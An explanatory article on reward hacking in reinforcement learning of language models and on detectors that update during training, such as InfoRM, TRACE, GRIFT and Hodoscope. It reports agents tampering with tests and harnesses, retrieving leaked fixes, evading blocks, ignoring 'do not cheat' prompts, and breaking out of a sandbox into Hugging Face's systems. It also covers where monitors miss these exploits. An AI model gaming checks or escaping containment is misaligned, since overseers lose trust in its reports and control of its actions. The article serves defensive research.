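# Defences against reward hacking that update themselves during reinforcement learning

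## What is reward hacking, and why would a defence need to update itself?

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system earns a high score in training without doing the task the score is meant to measure. It appears mostly in reinforcement learning, which improves a system by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach large language models coding, mathematics and conversation, but they can rarely measure what they want directly. Instead they use a proxy reward, which is something close to it that they can compute, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether another model rates an answer highly. An exploit is a particular way to raise the proxy reward without doing the task.

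Developers usually learn of an exploit when somebody reads the outputs and notices something odd, then patch the training set-up by hand. Researchers are trying to automate both steps so that the defence updates during training.

### How the training works

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic reinforcement learning loop using a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room's temperature, switches a heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random. Each update makes the choices that led to reward more likely, and after many attempts the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The rule that turns a situation into a choice is the policy, and one complete attempt at the task is a rollout.

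When the policy is a language model, the situation is a prompt and the choice is a whole written answer or, for a coding agent, a long series of commands and file edits. The reward normally arrives once, at the end. Unlike the thermostat, the model does not start from random behaviour, because it already has abilities from earlier training. Some of these, such as searching a file system or reading a test script, are as useful for an exploit as for honest work.

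A common update rule for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work and later applied at larger scale to its reasoning model R1. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, each answer gets a reward, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group. In the version that *OR Else* (2026) gives, the "advantage" of answer i is

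Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / max(std(r), δ)

where r stands for the group's rewards, std for their standard deviation (a measure of spread), and δ for a small positive number that prevents division by zero. If an answer scores above the group's mean, the update makes all its tokens (words or pieces of words) more probable. If it scores below the mean, they become less probable.

Suppose a policy trained with GRPO makes eight attempts at a hard programming task, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. Seven honest attempts fail, and one passes by copying the answer. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the copying attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each honest failure about −0.4. If four of the eight had passed, each success would have got only +1. GRPO therefore reinforces a success most strongly when it is rare, and its formula gives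 a rare exploit the same advantage as an equally rare honest solution. Once all eight attempts copy the answer, every advantage is zero, so the reward no longer pushes the policy in any direction, including back toward honest attempts.

Developers know that the reward is a proxy, so they often subtract from it a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A heavier penalty keeps the policy closer to the starting model but leaves it less free to increase its reward.

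### Three sources of reward

A verifier is a program that checks the result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a typical one for software repair. The team's pipeline takes a real bug fix from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the software to its broken state. A valid verifier must fail the broken version and pass the repaired one. The policy then attempts the repair and earns a pass or a fail. A common exploit is to look up the original fix online and paste it in. The software then works, but the policy has practised searching instead of debugging, which is the skill the developer wanted to train.

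A reward model is a neural network that learns to score outputs from people's choices between pairs of them. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers output a to output b is exp(rₐ) / (exp(rₐ) + exp(r_b)), and training adjusts the scores r to predict the recorded choices. The model also learns to reward features that only happened to accompany approval. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. The policy began mentioning goblins more often, even in conversations where nobody had selected that personality.

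A rubric is a written list of criteria, which a language model judge marks as met or unmet for each answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics for medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. The model being trained can exploit a judge that gives credit too easily. For example, a criterion might ask an answer to name a drug and warn of its main side effect, and the judge gives full credit to an answer that only names the drug. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that a training judge had given and three stronger judges had unanimously rejected. Of these, 36.0% were for half-met criteria, 34.6% were for something the answer merely implied or left out, and 29.4% were for a loose match, such as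 an answer on the right general topic.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces all of these to compression. An evaluator reduces a complicated human aim to a simple score, so very different behaviours get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may both earn full marks. Which one the policy learns depends largely on which is easier to produce.

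### From the boat race to test tampering

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known early case. They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the race. DeepMind (2020) later noted that rewards for intermediate steps can change which strategy is best. Circling was the better strategy under the game's scoring, so a more capable learner would have found it sooner.

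Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the behaviour. That is plausible for a boat on fire, since anyone who watches the video sees the problem. Exploits by language models are harder to spot. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, shipped its tasks in software images that still contained later versions of the code, including the fix. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) records that when the Chinese company Xiaomi trained the model Qwen3-32B on the unprocessed images, the policy increasingly looked for those later versions. Xiaomi's engineers measured this behaviour by counting commands in the rollouts that indicated it, and they followed SWE-bench's official remedy for their own images.

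The Qwen team made the same kind of repair, and also cut network access wherever a task did not need it. They then checked which exploits an internal model still used. It tampered with the tests in 3.69% of rollouts and with the harness that runs them in 8.25%. Neither seems to have helped, since those rollouts passed 47.29% and 41.47% of the time, compared with 59.99% overall. This is only a correlation, and a policy may resort to tampering on tasks it is already failing. The manual repairs had stopped several known exploits from earning extra reward, but rollouts that retrieved a ready-made solution, 4.32% of the total, still passed 72.34% of the time.

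Rogero (2026) gathers many such cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Rogero finds that agents often escalate when developers close one route. After the Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, for example, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Asking agents not to cheat does not help much either. In a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, which Rogero reproduces, a model hacked in 80% of attempts under the original prompt and in 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat." The rate rose to 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only the methods that the task's designer intended. Gaps of that size may be partly noise, but none of the wordings tested brought the rate below 70%.

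The evidence is less clear on whether more capable models hack more often. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, except for OpenAI's models in one and Anthropic's in the other, and a third with the opposite result. More capable models do seem to find more sophisticated exploits, which are harder for a defence to prepare for than more frequent ones.

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' attempts to cheat on their tasks "a primary driver" of the incident. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, and that they found a universal cheat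 for the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it. OpenAI later found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it.

### Why a fixed defence stops working

An evaluator can be trusted, at best, on the kinds of output its makers checked. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores well, which changes its outputs. Training itself therefore causes distribution shift, a mismatch between the data used to build a system and the data it later receives.

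*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports an early experiment on what happens when a reward model stops updating. The researchers trained game-playing agents against a reward model that learned from comparisons between pairs of clips one or two seconds long. Normally they collected comparisons throughout training. In one variant they collected them all at the beginning, when the agent could barely play, and results were poor. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. In this test, a program that knew the true game score supplied the comparisons, so human error cannot explain the failure. The reward model had learned only from a beginner's play and had captured only part of what mattered later.

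Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, estimate how far a fixed body of data can carry a policy. M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend in moving away from its starting point. In their mathematical model the true quality of each possible answer is a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The gain in true quality then cannot exceed

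σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K appears in this bound because a policy that has barely moved cannot have improved much. The logarithm appears because the data are limited. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. The best of N draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further does not raise the bound on true quality, though the proxy reward can keep rising.

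Because of the logarithm, a developer must roughly square the number of comparisons to double the distance that the data can support. The 300,000 comparisons in the largest experimental dataset would have to become about 90 billion. The formula fitted the experiments closely (R² between 97% and 99%), though they measured "true quality" by the score of a much larger reward model, not by a person's judgement. The theorem also assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing which answers will matter, so it does not cover a defence that updates itself, which relies on comparisons of the policy's current answers.

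Monitors, which read rollouts or the policy's internal activity and flag suspected reward hacking, face the same shift, and a policy may also learn to hide its reasoning when a monitor's verdict enters the reward. The Qwen team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". This is probably right in the long run, but a good fixed evaluator can last for a while. Mahmoud and colleagues regularly measured the share of a policy's newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions while the stronger judges' scores levelled off. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend. The mix of failures changed little during training under either judge. The policy trained with the weak judge found more of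 the same errors, which suggests that some updates need only correct a known weakness rather than discover a new exploit.

### The loop, and who does it now

A defence that keeps up with the policy has to detect a suspiciously high reward, confirm that an exploit produced it, constrain training so that the exploit no longer earns reward, and check again as the policy changes. People still do much of this work, and in the goblin affair they were involved at every step.

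OpenAI began to look at GPT-5.1's verbal habits only after users complained that the model, launched in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it, and they found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. Nobody found that alarming, and OpenAI did not investigate further until a later model made the habit obvious. In coding, the equivalent work is to read through rollouts, but a large training run produces far more of them than anyone can read.

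To confirm an exploit, a person has to connect the odd behaviour to the reward. A high score alone isn't evidence, because a real improvement also produces one. OpenAI's staff found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. They then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare the scores of outputs with and without the creature words. Counting suspicious commands, as Xiaomi does, takes less work but is cruder. The Qwen team found that 21.11% of rollouts searched a project's history, and these passed slightly less often than average, so a command that looks like cheating often doesn't benefit the policy.

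The constraint usually repairs whatever the exploit used. OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. When a coding task leaks its answer, an engineer deletes the later commit history or shuts off network access. Someone has to understand the exploit before they can make any of these repairs.

Checking again is the step that people most easily miss, because the next training run can start before they have done it. The Qwen team has partly automated this step. After each training interval, an AI reviewer reads a sample of rollouts and adds recurring tricks to the monitor's list. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins in its models' output only after GPT-5.5 had started training. Its employees saw goblins again when they tested the model, and they added an instruction to its prompt to keep them out.

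## Which measurable signals reveal an exploit nobody has described?

Good answers also earn high rewards, so no reward threshold can separate them from exploits. Treating every pass as suspect would also be wasteful. In the Qwen team's software-repair rollouts, only about one pass in twenty came from retrieving a ready-made solution.

Other numbers in a training log help little. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained on maths problems that leaked their answers with one trained on problems that did not. The length of the written reasoning and the distance from the starting model changed in similar ways in both runs, so neither distinguished the cheating model from the other.

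A detector for unknown exploits therefore needs some other measurement. Most proposals use anomaly detection, which models ordinary behaviour and flags departures from it. This doesn't require a description of the exploit in advance, but the designer still has to choose what to measure and what counts as ordinary.

### Distance from a trusted policy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave an early statement of this idea for reward hacking. They trained policies of different sizes on simulated tasks with nine flawed proxy rewards. In one task, the policy drives a car joining a highway. The developer wants short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small policies merge and slow the traffic slightly. Larger ones stop the car on the ramp, so the other cars keep moving fast while its passengers are stuck.

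True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly once the policy passed a certain size, so the trend among smaller policies did not predict the drop. The proxy and the true reward usually stayed positively correlated across a policy's rollouts even while the policy was hacking, so a positive correlation was weak evidence against hacking.

Pan and colleagues set up a detection benchmark called Polynomaly. The detector gets a trusted policy that a person has checked and judged acceptable, and must decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. Their baseline detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the same situation. A large gap means the trusted policy would have acted differently.

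The detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one, so 50% is chance. Across five tasks, the three detectors scored between 45.2% and 88.9%, and each fell below 60% on at least one task. The best detector on a pandemic-response task scored 88.1% there but 57.1% on one of the traffic tasks. A developer who didn't already know which policies were problematic could not have told which detector to use. The benchmark is also small, with 10 to 23 policies per task, and it tests detection on whole policies rather than single rollouts.

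A policy can also move away from the trusted one because it has improved, so distance is useful only if the detector measures something that changes when the policy exploits the reward but not when it honestly improves.

### Outliers among a reward model's features

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, looked for such a measure inside the reward model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots against a reward model.) A reward model first turns an answer into a list of internal numbers, its features, and then computes a score from them. The features normally carry a lot of information that has nothing to do with quality. The researchers' version, InfoRM, squeezes this out by training the reward model to maximise

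I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the pair of answers that a person compared, Y is the person's choice, S is the features, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The first term favours features that predict the choice. The second charges for anything else about the text that the features retain, and β, which worked best at 0.1, sets the price. Each answer ends up as 128 or 256 numbers.

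To find out what is ordinary, the researchers take outputs from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning and compute their features. They record the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. During training, an answer with features h gets the squared Mahalanobis distance

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary answers vary little. If the ordinary features follow a bell curve, its square, D², follows a chi-squared distribution, and the detector flags an answer when fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would lie that far out.

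Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with μ = (0, 0) and variances of 1 and 4. An answer at (3, 2) has D² = 3²/1 + 2²/4 = 10. The 1% cutoff for two features is 9.21, so the detector flags it. An answer at (2, 3) is as far from the centre in a straight line, but its D² is 2²/1 + 3²/4 = 6.25, so it passes, because the second feature often varies that much. With 128 features, ordinary answers would have an average D² of 128, and the cutoff would be about 168.

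Miao and colleagues track the share of answers beyond the cutoff during training. In runs against a standard reward model, the share stayed low at first, then rose sharply. To check that the outliers were hacks, they had GPT-4 label an answer as hacked if it was repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Across all combinations of four language models (seven to eight billion parameters) and 15 datasets, the hacked answers lay far from the pre-training outputs, while ordinary answers stayed close. GPT-4 also rated the chatbot better when they stopped a run as the outlier share rose than when they used the usual KL penalty.

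The compression seems essential, because outliers in a standard reward model's features did not reliably correspond to hacks. Two simpler measures, straight-line distance and the angle between feature lists, failed to separate hacks from other responses even in InfoRM's features.

However, the evidence consists of plots in which the groups separate visibly, with no error rate for individual answers. The researchers also trimmed extreme outputs from the reference set to make it fit a bell curve better. This narrows the ordinary range, so the true false-alarm rate may be higher than the nominal 1%. GPT-4 looked only for three familiar faults, so the evaluation would have counted any unfamiliar exploit as an ordinary answer.

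These features are still worth examining because the reward model's score depends only on them, so any exploit of the reward model has to work through them. But an exploit that combines values within their ordinary ranges would escape detection.

### How much work an answer took

A verifier that runs unit tests has no internal features to examine, so researchers examine the policy instead. Wang, Joshi and colleagues assume that an exploit is usually easier than the task. Their method, TRACE, cuts off the model's reasoning at several points and forces it to answer immediately each time. For maths problems, it samples five forced answers per cut and records how many earn the reward. A model that is solving the problem needs most of its reasoning before the forced answers succeed, while one that has read the answer off the prompt succeeds almost from the start, however long it goes on writing.

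The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. The detector flags an answer whose score exceeds the average for the policy before reinforcement learning, on the assumption that the initial policy does not hack. It needs no labels. The researchers tested it only on answers that had earned the full reward, so the reward could not distinguish hacks from honest answers.

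One verifier in the TRACE experiments accepted any negative number as correct. The policy learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of its answer. A language model reading the reasoning found little wrong with it, but TRACE, which forces the policy to answer early, caught the trick because the early answers were already negative. On maths problems with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0, against about 0.7 for the language model reader. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the language model reader below 0.1. By grouping answers by TRACE score and comparing the text in each group, the researchers could also identify the loopholes.

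TRACE has nothing to measure when a policy writes no reasoning, and one small model in the coding test stopped writing any. It should also struggle with exploits that take more effort than the task. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, spent days trying to get their cheat past the scorer.

### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does not rely on the assumption about effort. Its method, GRIFT, represents each answer by the change to the model's weights that training on it would cause. The hypothesis is that copying an answer and working it out involve different internal computation, so they change the weights in different directions even when the text looks the same.

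For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the method starts from the standard training loss

L(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is large when the model finds the answer improbable. The gradient of L shows how each weight would have to move to make the answer more likely. A full gradient has billions of entries, so GRIFT picks the five layers where the model's internal state changes most from one layer to the next, attaches a small set of extra weights to them, and computes the gradient for those alone. A fixed random matrix then shrinks the result to 1,024 numbers, and the method scales it to length 1. This is the answer's fingerprint.

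A standard clustering algorithm, K-means, next divides the fingerprints into two groups. The algorithm cannot tell which group is cheating. To settle that, a reader looks at the 16 answers nearest the centre of each group, without being told what the loophole is, and marks each as a hack, honest or unclear. The group with the larger honest share becomes the honest one. In the experiments GPT-5.3 stood in for a human expert. Every other answer then gets a score according to its distance from the two centres. If d⁻ is its squared distance from the hacking centre and d⁺ from the honest one, the score is

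S = exp(−d⁻) / (exp(−d⁺) + exp(−d⁻))

An answer with d⁻ = 0.3 and d⁺ = 0.9, for example, scores about 0.65, which puts it on the hacking side.

The researchers tested GRIFT on maths and coding tasks whose prompts leaked the answer, and on multiple-choice logic questions, where a policy can earn reward by guessing. To identify hacks in the maths and coding tasks, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. They counted a response as a hack if the model was right when given the correct answer and wrong when given the false one. For the logic questions, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

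GRIFT reached an F1 of around 80% on both code and logic, compared with about 60% for TRACE. A language model that read every answer scored about 10% on code and 40% on logic. In the early steps of the maths run, GRIFT scored 77% and 76%, while neither rival got above 53%. Clustering the model's internal activations from the same layers, instead of gradients, gave 65% and 66%. The gradients therefore seem to add something, though the activations already contained much of the signal.

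The comparison with the language model reader is not quite even, because that reader was Qwen2.5 (72 or 32 billion parameters), while GRIFT used the much stronger GPT-5.3 to inspect its samples. Running GPT-5.3 over every answer would have cost far more, which is the practical argument for GRIFT. It might not have helped much either, because GPT-5.3 missed many hacks in the coding test. It picked the right group as the honest one at every checkpoint and marked 94% to 100% of its samples from that group as honest, but the wrong-hint test put the group's honest share at only 55% to 59%.

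### Comparing groups of runs

A leaked answer in a prompt is a simple exploit. For agents that issue hundreds of commands, a useful signal is often an action that one group of runs contains far more of than another. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool on this principle. It splits each run into single actions and has a language model summarise each one without the details of the particular task. It then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map where similar actions lie close together. For each group g the tool estimates the density f of actions at every point p of the map and computes

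Δ(p) = f_g(p) − average of f(p) over the other groups

A region with high Δ contains actions typical only of that group. A person clicks on a few of them and decides whether they are cheating or just a different way of working.

Zhong and colleagues used this tool to find a previously unreported flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code. The deleted code was still in the project's history, and one model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a conspicuous cluster of commands that browsed that history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

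The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer must read before finding a confirmed exploit. With the tool, the average was 1, 4 and 3 on three benchmarks, compared with 6, 91 and 29 for random sampling. The comparison between groups mattered mainly on one benchmark. On the other two, the tool did almost as well using only the density of actions within the suspect group.

A language model alone might have missed this kind of exploit. When researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent that had retrieved the fix from the project history on another benchmark, the model called the command "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it the report describing the exploit.

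### Labels, names and cost

Detection becomes much cheaper if a developer already has thousands of labelled exploits. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a 14-million-parameter network on a laptop, using 5,689 labelled runs by command-line agents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean runs, it caught 83% of the hacks in tasks it had not seen. GPT-5.4 caught 71% on a somewhat easier selection of the same runs. Belenky and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 costs roughly a cent per run and their detector a ten-thousandth of a cent. But the detector learned from hacks by agents that had been told to cheat, so it may not catch a new kind.

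They first tried to avoid relying on fixed labels by clustering the runs, asking a language model to name each cluster, adding the names as new training labels and repeating the process. Three rounds gave four names, such as "fabricate-verifier-outputs". The clusters' agreement with the true hacks was 0.054, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the names reflected the wording of the naming prompt more than the runs. GRIFT can use a language model in this role because it asks the model an easier question, which of two groups looks more like cheating.

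| Signal | Needs labelled exploits? | Who decides that it is an exploit? | Cost per rollout | If exploits are the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM distance | No, but needs human preference data | Nobody, since every outlier counts as a hack | About k² operations for k features, once the reward model has run | Reference is fixed, so it still works |
| TRACE | No | A threshold from the initial policy | Several extra generations at each cut | Reference is fixed, so it still works |
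| GRIFT | No | A reader of 32 sample answers | 2.8 minutes, as reported | Fails |
| Hodoscope | No | A person | A summary and an embedding for each action | Works if another group is clean |
| Small trained detector | Yes, thousands | The existing labels | About a millionth of a dollar | Depends on resemblance to the labelled hacks |

GRIFT's reported running time looks high for one gradient computation on a model of four billion parameters. If the figure is right, checking every rollout is impractical. The researchers' own logic run generated 256 answers per training step, and fingerprinting them would take a single machine about 12 hours, or roughly three minutes per answer. GRIFT's shortcuts do save time, since computing the gradient for all the weights took 120 minutes per answer, but for now GRIFT is better suited to occasional checks on a sample.

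### When the exploit becomes the norm

In the maths run, GRIFT's F1 fell from 67% at step 15 to 16% at step 20, when about 92% of answers were hacks. K-means tends to produce groups of similar size, so it split the hacks instead of isolating the few honest answers. F1 for clustering text embeddings and internal activations also collapsed at step 20, to 15% and 20% respectively, which suggests that the problem is the clustering, not the gradients. On the logic questions, a third group of fingerprints had appeared by step 25, and forcing the fingerprints into two groups also reduced accuracy somewhat.

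Wang, Pham and colleagues reply that detection matters most early, before the exploit has spread. That is reasonable, but the early period may be short. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes experiments in which a small policy trained for 300 steps on maths problems against language model judges. Exploitation was "winner-take-all within a run". The winning exploit crowded out the rest, so each run with a takeover revealed only one or two exploits. The researchers had planted the exploits in the policy's earlier training data to make them more likely, so the speed may not carry over to ordinary training. If the winner-take-all pattern does carry over, a developer who removes the winning exploit should expect others to appear that were rare in the earlier outputs, and will need to run the detector again.

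Detectors with a fixed reference avoid this failure. InfoRM compares each answer with outputs from before reinforcement learning, and TRACE compares the effort behind it with the initial policy's, so an exploit remains unusual even when every answer contains it. But the reference becomes outdated. A policy that has learned to solve harder problems may also produce unusual features or reach its answers sooner, so legitimate answers are likely to fall outside the old range more often as training continues. Refitting the reference on recent outputs would correct for this, but if an exploit has already spread, the refitted detector would treat it as normal.

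## Can a language model read the training logs and name a new exploit?

An unusual fingerprint marks an answer as suspect but doesn't show what the policy is doing. Language models could work that out, although those that read one answer at a time missed most of the hacks on leaked coding tasks. In newer studies, the model compares many answers, either side by side or across the steps of a training run.

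### Why one answer can look innocent

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built an exploit that is easy to see but hard to recognise as an exploit. An agent must reconcile a fixed list of orders with delivery records. Its score is the share of orders in its report that it has marked complete, and it can add orders to the report. An agent that has finished two of the four required orders scores 50%. If it adds two orders that nobody asked for and completes them, it scores four out of six, or 67%, without getting any further with the task.

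Kezendirane scripted 30 episodes of this kind and showed them to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One of the prompts defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. Gemini flagged none of the episodes. It usually described the extra orders correctly but classified the episode as an unfinished task. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 episodes in the second batch, but its explanations described actions that had not happened.

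Gemini had read the log correctly but had not connected an ordinary action to how the score was computed. Comparing answers from different stages of training can make that connection easier to see. A friendly closing line on one medical answer is not suspicious, but if the line is rare early in training and later ends most high-scoring answers, the change needs an explanation.

### Comparing attempts side by side

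Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this on 517 trajectories, which are full records of a coding agent's messages, commands and results. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, with simulated tool use, and three software engineers checked them. Of these, 249 are benign and the rest illustrate 54 kinds of hack. The benchmark, TRACE, is unrelated to the detector of the same name that measures reasoning effort.

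The researchers gave each detector model either one trajectory or a group of five or ten, and asked it to pick out the hacks. The groups imitate those in GRPO. They set the benign ratio, the share of honest trajectories in a group, to 25%, 50% or 90%.

The best model, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% on single trajectories and 63% on groups. This rate is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacks and one for benign trajectories, not the share of hacks caught. A coin toss would score about 50%, because about half the trajectories are benign, so 45% is very poor. Claude Opus 4.5 did badly because it missed most of the hacks, though it never flagged a benign trajectory as a hack. Its score rose the most with grouping, by 34 points.

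Most of the improvement came from going from one trajectory to five, and going to ten added little more. The models also described the hacks more accurately when more of the trajectories in the group were benign. Comparing trajectories therefore works best while the exploit is still rare, as does GRIFT's clustering.

The detectors were good at recognising mechanical exploits, such as editing tests or hard-coding the expected outputs, and scored between 0.6 and 0.95 for naming the right kind of hack. They scored between 0 and 0.4 on exploits that are recognisable only by knowing what the task was for, such as using information leaked in the prompt, misusing a tool, or padding code with comments. Detectors often did not count a hack as one because the user in the trajectory had accepted the result, or because the agent had been open about the shortcut. They also classified some hacks as merely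 poor engineering.

The gain from grouping may be different in training. Each trajectory has its own invented scenario, so the groups seem to mix unrelated tasks, whereas GRPO would supply several attempts at the same task. Judging single trajectories may also work better than 45% suggests. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave single transcripts to six inexpensive models with a different prompt. On these trajectories combined with MALT, a collection of agent runs from METR, the four strongest models with complete results were 76% to 83% accurate. Accuracy is not the same measure as the 45%, but the prompt probably explains part of the gap. The same four models were 11 to 16 points more accurate on the other datasets, which have no long records of tool use.

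### A test bed with a known onset

To test whether a model can find when an exploit began to spread, researchers need to know the answer, and in ordinary training nobody does. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test bed called CHERRL that supplies it. Two language model judges read every answer. One scores it against the rubric. The other looks only for a planted feature and returns b = 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if not. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on

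reward = rubric score + 0.5 · b

while the researchers record the two parts separately. They planted one feature per run: particular words, a three-part layout, warm closing phrases or self-praise. They tried each of the four on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions. The policy learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight runs.

To date the onset, the researchers tracked the average gap between the reward and the rubric score at every step, along with the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. The bonus is 0.5, so an average gap of 0.10 means that one answer in five is earning it. The onset is the first step at which both measures, smoothed over five steps, pass their thresholds. Because the choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 combinations, took the most common result as the reference and kept the full range.

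The reference onsets ran from step 68 to step 478. An exploit tended to spread sooner if its feature already accompanied good answers. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. On the instruction-following tasks, self-praise had a ratio of 0.53 and spread at step 478, while the favoured words had a ratio of 1.09 and spread at step 116. If this pattern holds beyond six runs, exploits that look most like good work will spread fastest.

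### How the detection agent searches

Wang, Hao and colleagues then built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language model that uses tools to investigate a training log. The log contains the step, prompt, answer, rubric and total score, but not the separate scores. The agent can read answers from any step, compute statistics, write Python code and keep a list of hypotheses.

In the agent's cleanest search, the exploit was a closing phrase that the judge favoured in medical answers. The agent first sampled answers from early, middle and late in the run, and noticed that many late ones ended by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more. It counted this phrase at several steps to find the period in which it became common, then read the steps in that period closely. It issued an alert naming step 91, the same step as the reference, and reported as evidence that the phrase was absent or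 weak before the rise and persistent afterwards.

The same strategy worked on an instruction-following run in which the judge favoured words related to "empower". Without any hint about the words, the agent found them in the answers, saw that they were increasingly associated with high scores, and put the onset at step 115, one step before the reference. Self-praise was harder to count because it has no fixed wording, so the agent relied more on reading high-scoring answers and refining its description. It put the onset at step 480, two steps after the reference.

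The search went wrong on the "empower" run in a development version that used a different model, Qwen3-235B. The model compared little more than the first and last steps. It correctly recognised the exploit but put the onset at step 631, the end of the log, where the exploit was most obvious. The exploit had begun at step 116.

### Accuracy, names and cost

The researchers chose those four searches as illustrations. The table gives the agent's average estimates and the name it gave each exploit, over repeated trials with the model Qwen3.5-plus.

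| Planted feature | Tasks | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate | Agent's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | Meta-commentary framing |
| "Empower" words | Instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | Verbosity, "empower" spam |
| Three-part layout | Instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | Format template |
| "Feel free" closing | Medical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Length inflation |
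| Warm closing | Medical | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Meta-commentary padding |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Self-praise framing |

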